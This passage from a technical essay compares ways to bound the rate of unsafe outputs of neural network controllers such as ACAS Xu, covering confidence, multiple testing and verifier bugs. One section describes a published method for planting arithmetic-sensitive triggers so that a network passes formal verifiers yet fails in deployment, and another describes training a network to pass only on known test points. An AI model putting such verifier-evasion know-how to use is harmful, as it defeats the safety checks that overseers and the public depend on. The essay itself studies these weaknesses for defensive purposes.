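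In practice, the moved copies are not fully independent. More steps reduce their dependence but take more time. The method can also miss violations completely if the scores of nearby inputs don't indicate them. If a network's output stays high everywhere except in one narrow dip, the surviving points may gather around some other relatively low area and never reach the dip.

If a network is perfectly safe, the levels never reach a violation. If the condition in the example were that the output must be at least −5.01, the levels would keep approaching −5 without end. Webb and colleagues therefore chose a minimum probability and stopped the search when the running estimate fell below it. The algorithm then returns zero, which means only that its estimate was below the cut-off. This result neither proves safety nor gives an upper bound with a known failure probability. When the method does find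 a violation, running the network on that input confirms it.

Webb and colleagues report that their method could reproduce the results of formal verification on benchmark problems and worked on larger networks. It needs only the network's outputs, so it does not depend on ReLUs or any other particular design. This makes it a more relevant competitor than plain sampling when violations are rare, but in their counting papers, Marzari and colleagues compare their methods only with plain sampling.

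### A fair comparison

Settling the dispute requires a benchmark of networks with known, very small violation rates, on which every method gets the same hardware and time limit. The rates should range from about one in 10,000 to well below one in a billion, and some networks should have no violations. Each random method should run many times, since a single run can miss violations by chance, as in the small-rate experiment. Every method should also report an interval, so that nobody mistakes a sampled rate of 0% for proof that a network has no violations.

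One could create such networks by adding violations to a network that a verifier has proved safe. Suppose the network has five inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1. A new neuron that activates only when the inputs sum to more than 4.9587 is active in a corner that makes up one billionth of the domain. If this neuron has a large enough effect on the output, nearly all of the inputs that activate it become violations. Importance splitting would probably do badly on this network, because the neuron has no effect on the output outside that corner. The benchmark should therefore also include trained networks with small violation rates that an exact counter has measured.

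In an hour, plain sampling could test about seven billion points on a network the size of ACAS Xu. If one input in 1.5 billion were unsafe, sampling would find at least one violation with 99% probability. A counter that uses verification, given the same hour, would have to measure even lower rates or prove that there are no violations to find something that sampling would probably miss.

Sampling is much worse at detecting rare violations on large networks because each sample takes longer. The 152-layer network in the PROVERO paper takes 70.9 milliseconds per image, which allows only about 51,000 samples in an hour, so violation rates below 0.009% could go unnoticed. Verification would be most useful on networks like this, but they are also the hardest to verify.

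## What the confidence covers and what must be trusted

ACAS Xu network 3_3 has no violations of φ2. A complete verifier, CountingProVe, ε-ProVe and plain sampling each support a different true statement about the network.

| Method | Statement about network 3_3 | Violations the statement allows, per million inputs | Failure probability δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | There are no violations | 0 | none |
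| CountingProVe | The violation rate is at most 2.54% | 25,400 | 0.78% |
| ε-ProVe | At least 99.5% of the accepted region is safe | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| A million random points, all safe | The violation rate is at most 0.00046% | 4.6 | 1% |

A guarantee with a small δ can still permit many violations. ε-ProVe has the smallest δ of the three random methods, but even when its guarantee is true, its region can contain about a thousand times as many violations as plain sampling allows.

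If one of the three random statements is false, it is probably off by only a small amount. A region with 1% violations, twice what ε-ProVe allows, would pass 3,500 random tests less than once in a trillion attempts. If the violation rate were 10 per million, a million random points would all be safe only 0.005% of the time. For CountingProVe, the Markov's inequality argument that gives 0.78% also shows that the upper bound is more than one percentage point too low in at most 0.024% of cases.

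### What the probability ranges over

The failure probability is the share of the algorithm's possible runs on one fixed network that fail. It is not a share of the inputs the network will receive in use or of the networks someone might test.

ε-ProVe can accept a region even if 0.5% of its volume is unsafe. If an aircraft spends a tenth of its time in that unsafe part, its controller fails a tenth of the time. The guarantee still holds because it limits only the unsafe share of the region's volume. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% would not change the failure rate.

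The probability that an approved network is good can also be much lower than the stated confidence. A company might test 1,000 networks and approve each one whose upper bound on the rate of unsafe inputs, at 99% confidence, is below 3%. If 990 of the networks have rates above 3%, about ten of them could pass by luck. If the other ten networks are good and all pass, about half of the approved networks are bad. This can happen even though each test has the stated confidence, because so few of the networks were good to begin with.

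The guarantee also assumes that nobody chose the network to suit the random numbers. A developer who knew which million points a tester would draw could train a network to be safe on exactly those points.

### Many checks, many networks, many attempts

If 100 independent checks each have 99% confidence, the chance that all 100 statements are true could be as low as 37%. Dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of checks, and holding each check to the result, keeps the chance of any false statement within the original limit. This follows from the union bound and holds even if the checks depend on one another. The next table shows how much work each check requires when all 100 statements must be true with the confidence that one had before.

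| Method and overall confidence | One check | Each of 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| CountingProVe, runs per end (99%) | 383 | 715 |
| Plain sampling, margin of one point (99%) | 26,500 samples | 49,500 samples |
| ε-ProVe, samples per region, 10,000 regions (99.9%) | 3,220 | 4,140 |
| ApproxMC, runs (80%) | 9 | about 100 |

The increase is small for ε-ProVe because its sample size already allows for many regions. It is large for ApproxMC because a single run can fail 36% of the time, so the median needs many runs to become very reliable. CountingProVe's running time less than doubles, but it was already long. At the speed of the published ACAS Xu tests, 100 checks would take 35 days instead of 19.

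Ranking networks needs the same care, because the network with the lowest estimate is often partly lucky. Suppose 36 networks all have a violation rate of 2%, and a user tests each on 1,000 random points. The lowest estimate will typically be about 1.1%. Each 99% interval has up to a 0.5% chance that its upper end falls below the true rate. Because the rates and sample sizes are equal, the chosen network's upper end is too low whenever any of the 36 is, which can happen up to 16.5% of the time. The user could apply the union bound to all 36, but drawing a fresh sample for the chosen network alone takes less computation. The new points played no part in the choice, so the ordinary 99% confidence applies.

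Repeating a test until it gives the desired answer makes a bad network more likely to pass. If the network has a 1% chance of passing each time, it has a 9.6% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts and a 50% chance in 69. A user who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can assign half of the total failure probability to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, so that the shares never add up to more than the total. With β = 0.02, halving the failure probability takes 50 more runs of CountingProVe, so one end of the interval needs 433 runs on the first attempt instead of 383, then 483 on the second and 533 on the third.

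### If the exact count is wrong

More repetitions make an unlucky result less likely, but they can't correct a verifier that makes the same mistake every time. CountingProVe's proof holds only if the leaf counts are correct, at least on average, and the factor 2^(s − β) multiplies any error in them. After 45 cuts, the factor is about 35 trillion. On a five-input grid with 1,001 values per input, one wrongly counted point in the leaf would add 3.5 percentage points to that run's estimate.

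Occasional errors of this kind do little harm, because CountingProVe keeps only the smallest estimate. Systematic errors are more serious. If the estimates are too high by a proportion e on average, Markov's inequality limits the chance that one run overestimates to (1 + e) × 2^(−β). With β = 0.02 and 350 runs, the failure probability guaranteed by the proof rises quickly:

| Average overcount | Guaranteed limit on the failure probability |
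|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78% |
| 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 1.4% or more | no guarantee |

An incomplete verifier can cause this problem, as Marzari and colleagues acknowledge. CountingProVe uses the count of violations for its lower bound and a count of safe points for its upper bound. Overcounting violations raises the lower bound, and overcounting safe points reduces the upper bound, so the interval becomes too narrow. Overcounting therefore matters even to someone who wants a cautious estimate of the danger. Counting every undecided region as zero would avoid this but widen the interval.

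The verifier errors to worry about are false proofs that a region has no violations, because they give no input to check. If a verifier wrongly reports a violation, anyone can catch the error by running the network on the reported input. CountingProVe's upper bound and the certified bounds from branch and bound both depend on proofs that regions have no violations being correct. ε-ProVe and plain sampling don't use a verifier, so they avoid this risk.

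### Verified networks that behave differently in use

A verifier's correct result about the mathematical network can also fail to hold for the program that runs it. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order may vary with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed together.

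In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to hide behaviour from verifiers. They added neurons that detect how the computer does its arithmetic to a classifier of handwritten digits. One such neuron adds 512 small numbers that total 2, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again. In that order, the result is 2. If the huge number comes first, rounding removes all the small ones and the result is 0, which triggers a change in the network's answers. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images normally and on 0.11% when a trigger was active.

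They built triggers for number precision (32-bit or 64-bit) and for the order of addition, and tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups on 100 images. They also ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments that differed in software, processor and batch size.

| Trigger | Set-ups that missed it | Environments that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | 10 of 10 | one of the two precisions |
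| Order of addition, easiest for verifiers | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

The set-ups included β-CROWN, which is from the same family as the α,β-CROWN verifier used on ACAS Xu. A counter that relied on any of these set-ups could report almost no violations for a network that fails on nearly every input it receives in use.

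These are deliberate attacks, and no test environment activated the hardest trigger. Rounding usually changes the output of an ordinary trained network only slightly, so it should affect only inputs very close to the border between safe and unsafe. Its effect on a violation rate of 1% or 2% is probably negligible. Rounding matters more for a claim that there are no violations, or for a network from an untrusted supplier.

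Szász and colleagues also proved that one common verification method, which carries intervals through the network, is reliable for the deployed program if the program always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They do not provide a verifier that handles unknown or changing orders, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

Plain sampling runs the actual program, so it can reveal such behaviour, but only if the program runs under the same conditions as in use. On a graphics card with the PyTorch library, the network with the easiest order trigger had 98.11% accuracy when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. A tester who runs a million samples in large batches could therefore miss a failure that affects a controller handling one input at a time.

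### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Verifiers can be wrong about the mathematical network too. Yang and colleagues note that tools in the annual verification competition have repeatedly given incorrect answers. The competition can also miss errors, because the organisers treat a network as safe on a problem if no verifier finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof of safety can count as correct.

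Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built problems whose answers do not depend on a verifier. In one design, the first layers turn each input x into

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b).

This equals t whenever x is between a and b. If the allowed range lies within those limits, the rest of the network, however large and complicated, receives a constant. The answer can't change, but a verifier still has to prove that.

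They ran five verifiers on 225 problems, all of them safe:

| Verifier | Correctly proved safe | Wrongly reported a violation | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 35 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 65 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 98 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 122 |

Eight of the 773 definite answers (about 1%) were wrong. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Some problems allowed input changes up to 99.9% of the distance at which the network's answer changes, so a small rounding error could make the result wrong. The true answers are also not all equally certain. For 31 problems, an optimisation program calculated that distance. For another 22, the evidence that no violation exists is a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which could miss one.

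All eight errors were false reports of violations, which are easier to check than false proofs of safety. The main benchmark could not reveal false proofs of safety, because every problem in it was safe. A separate test on unsafe networks found one cause of them in a popular verifier that the paper does not name. When several outputs would each count as a violation, the verifier checked them one by one but could return only the result of the last check, so it could report a network safe even after an earlier check had found a violation. The developers have since fixed the error.

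This bug is particularly relevant to counting because the exact counter also checks the negation of the property. A violation of φ2 means that "clear of conflict" scores higher than all four other advisories. To find out whether a region is entirely unsafe, the counter uses the verifier to search for an input that gives at least one of the other four an equal or higher score. The verifier could get this type of query wrong because it is a list of alternatives. It might have missed the safe points, and the counter would then have added the whole region to the violation count. A verifier that works well on the original property may therefore still fail on its negation, although there is no evidence that the bug affected any published count.

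### Certified counts

Tan and colleagues addressed such errors for ApproxMC, which counts solutions of Boolean formulas. They proved its guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. They then built a checker that examines each run, so the user doesn't need to trust the counter or its solver.

For each of the nine repetitions in a standard run, the counter supplies a certificate with three parts:

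1. The number of parity constraints, m.
2. A list of solutions that remain with m − 1 constraints, long enough to show that fewer than m would have left too many.
3. A list of all the solutions that remain with m constraints.

The checker confirms each listed solution by substituting it into the formula. The solver must also prove that no solution is missing from the last list, and a separate verified program checks that proof. In one repetition on the pigeon example from the section on hashing, the certificate lists 73 solutions before the last constraint and 51 after it.

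The theorem covers any counter, including a faulty one. The probability that the checker accepts a count outside the permitted range is at most δ. If a certificate is invalid, the checker returns an error instead of a count.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 1,896 formulas. ApproxMC solved 1,211 of them without certificates and 1,202 with them, so producing certificates had little effect on how many it solved. The checker confirmed 1,018 of the 1,202 counts, or 84.7%, and ran out of time or memory on the others. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting.

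The work also exposed several errors. The solver had a bug in its handling of parity constraints that its usual automated tests could not find. ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, and some random seeds could make it run forever. The published proof omitted the condition that the tolerance ε be at most 1, which one of its steps requires. The published proofs for CountingProVe and ε-ProVe also have gaps, in steps that a proof assistant would not have accepted.

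Yang and colleagues' counter for binarized networks uses an extended version of this system, which fully certified 86% of their counting problems. The checker failed to confirm only five of the counts that came with certificates, so in nearly all the uncertified cases the counter had not finished. Certification again revealed a bug that was hard to find by ordinary testing, this time in the new code for neurons. Binarized networks also avoid the rounding problem because they need no floating-point arithmetic.

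A certificate proves that a run followed the algorithm correctly with the random bits it received, but not that those bits produced an accurate count. With the usual δ of 20%, up to one run in five may give a certified count outside the permitted range. The checker also has to trust that the bits are uniform and independent. Someone could repeat the count with new bits until they got a result they liked, and every certificate would be valid. A tester could prevent this by announcing in advance a public source for the random bits, such as a future lottery draw.

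### Certificates for ReLU networks

No comparable system certifies counts for ReLU networks. Yang and colleagues write that certified reasoning for network verifiers is still at an early stage, and report that conventional verifiers have no fully verified proof checker.

Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, a proof that a region is safe can be a short list of multipliers. For example, in the upper left quarter of the square for the small network from the first section, x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0.5. The second neuron is always active there, so the proof needs only two cases. If the first neuron is also active, the output is 10x₂ − 8x₁. Multiplying the limits on x₂ and x₁ by 10 and 8 shows that the output is at least 5 − 4 = 1. If the first neuron is inactive, the output is 9x₂ − 3x₁, which is at least 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. Together, these bounds prove the quarter safe. Checking such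 a proof takes only exact multiplication and addition, but a large network may require an enormous number of cases.

Certifying a branch-and-bound count would take one such proof for every settled region but no random bits. CountingProVe would need an extra safeguard because its counter chooses where to cut, whereas ApproxMC's random bits completely determine its parity constraints and leave a dishonest counter no useful choices. If the coin tosses were known in advance, a dishonest counter could choose each cut so that all the violations fell on the side to be kept, doubling the estimate every time. The checker would therefore have to reveal each coin toss only after the counter had committed to a cut, or repeat the sampling that determined the cut.

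Plain sampling is the easiest method to certify, because anyone with the random bits can generate the same points, run the network on them and recount the violations. For a million points on an ACAS Xu network, this takes less than a second.
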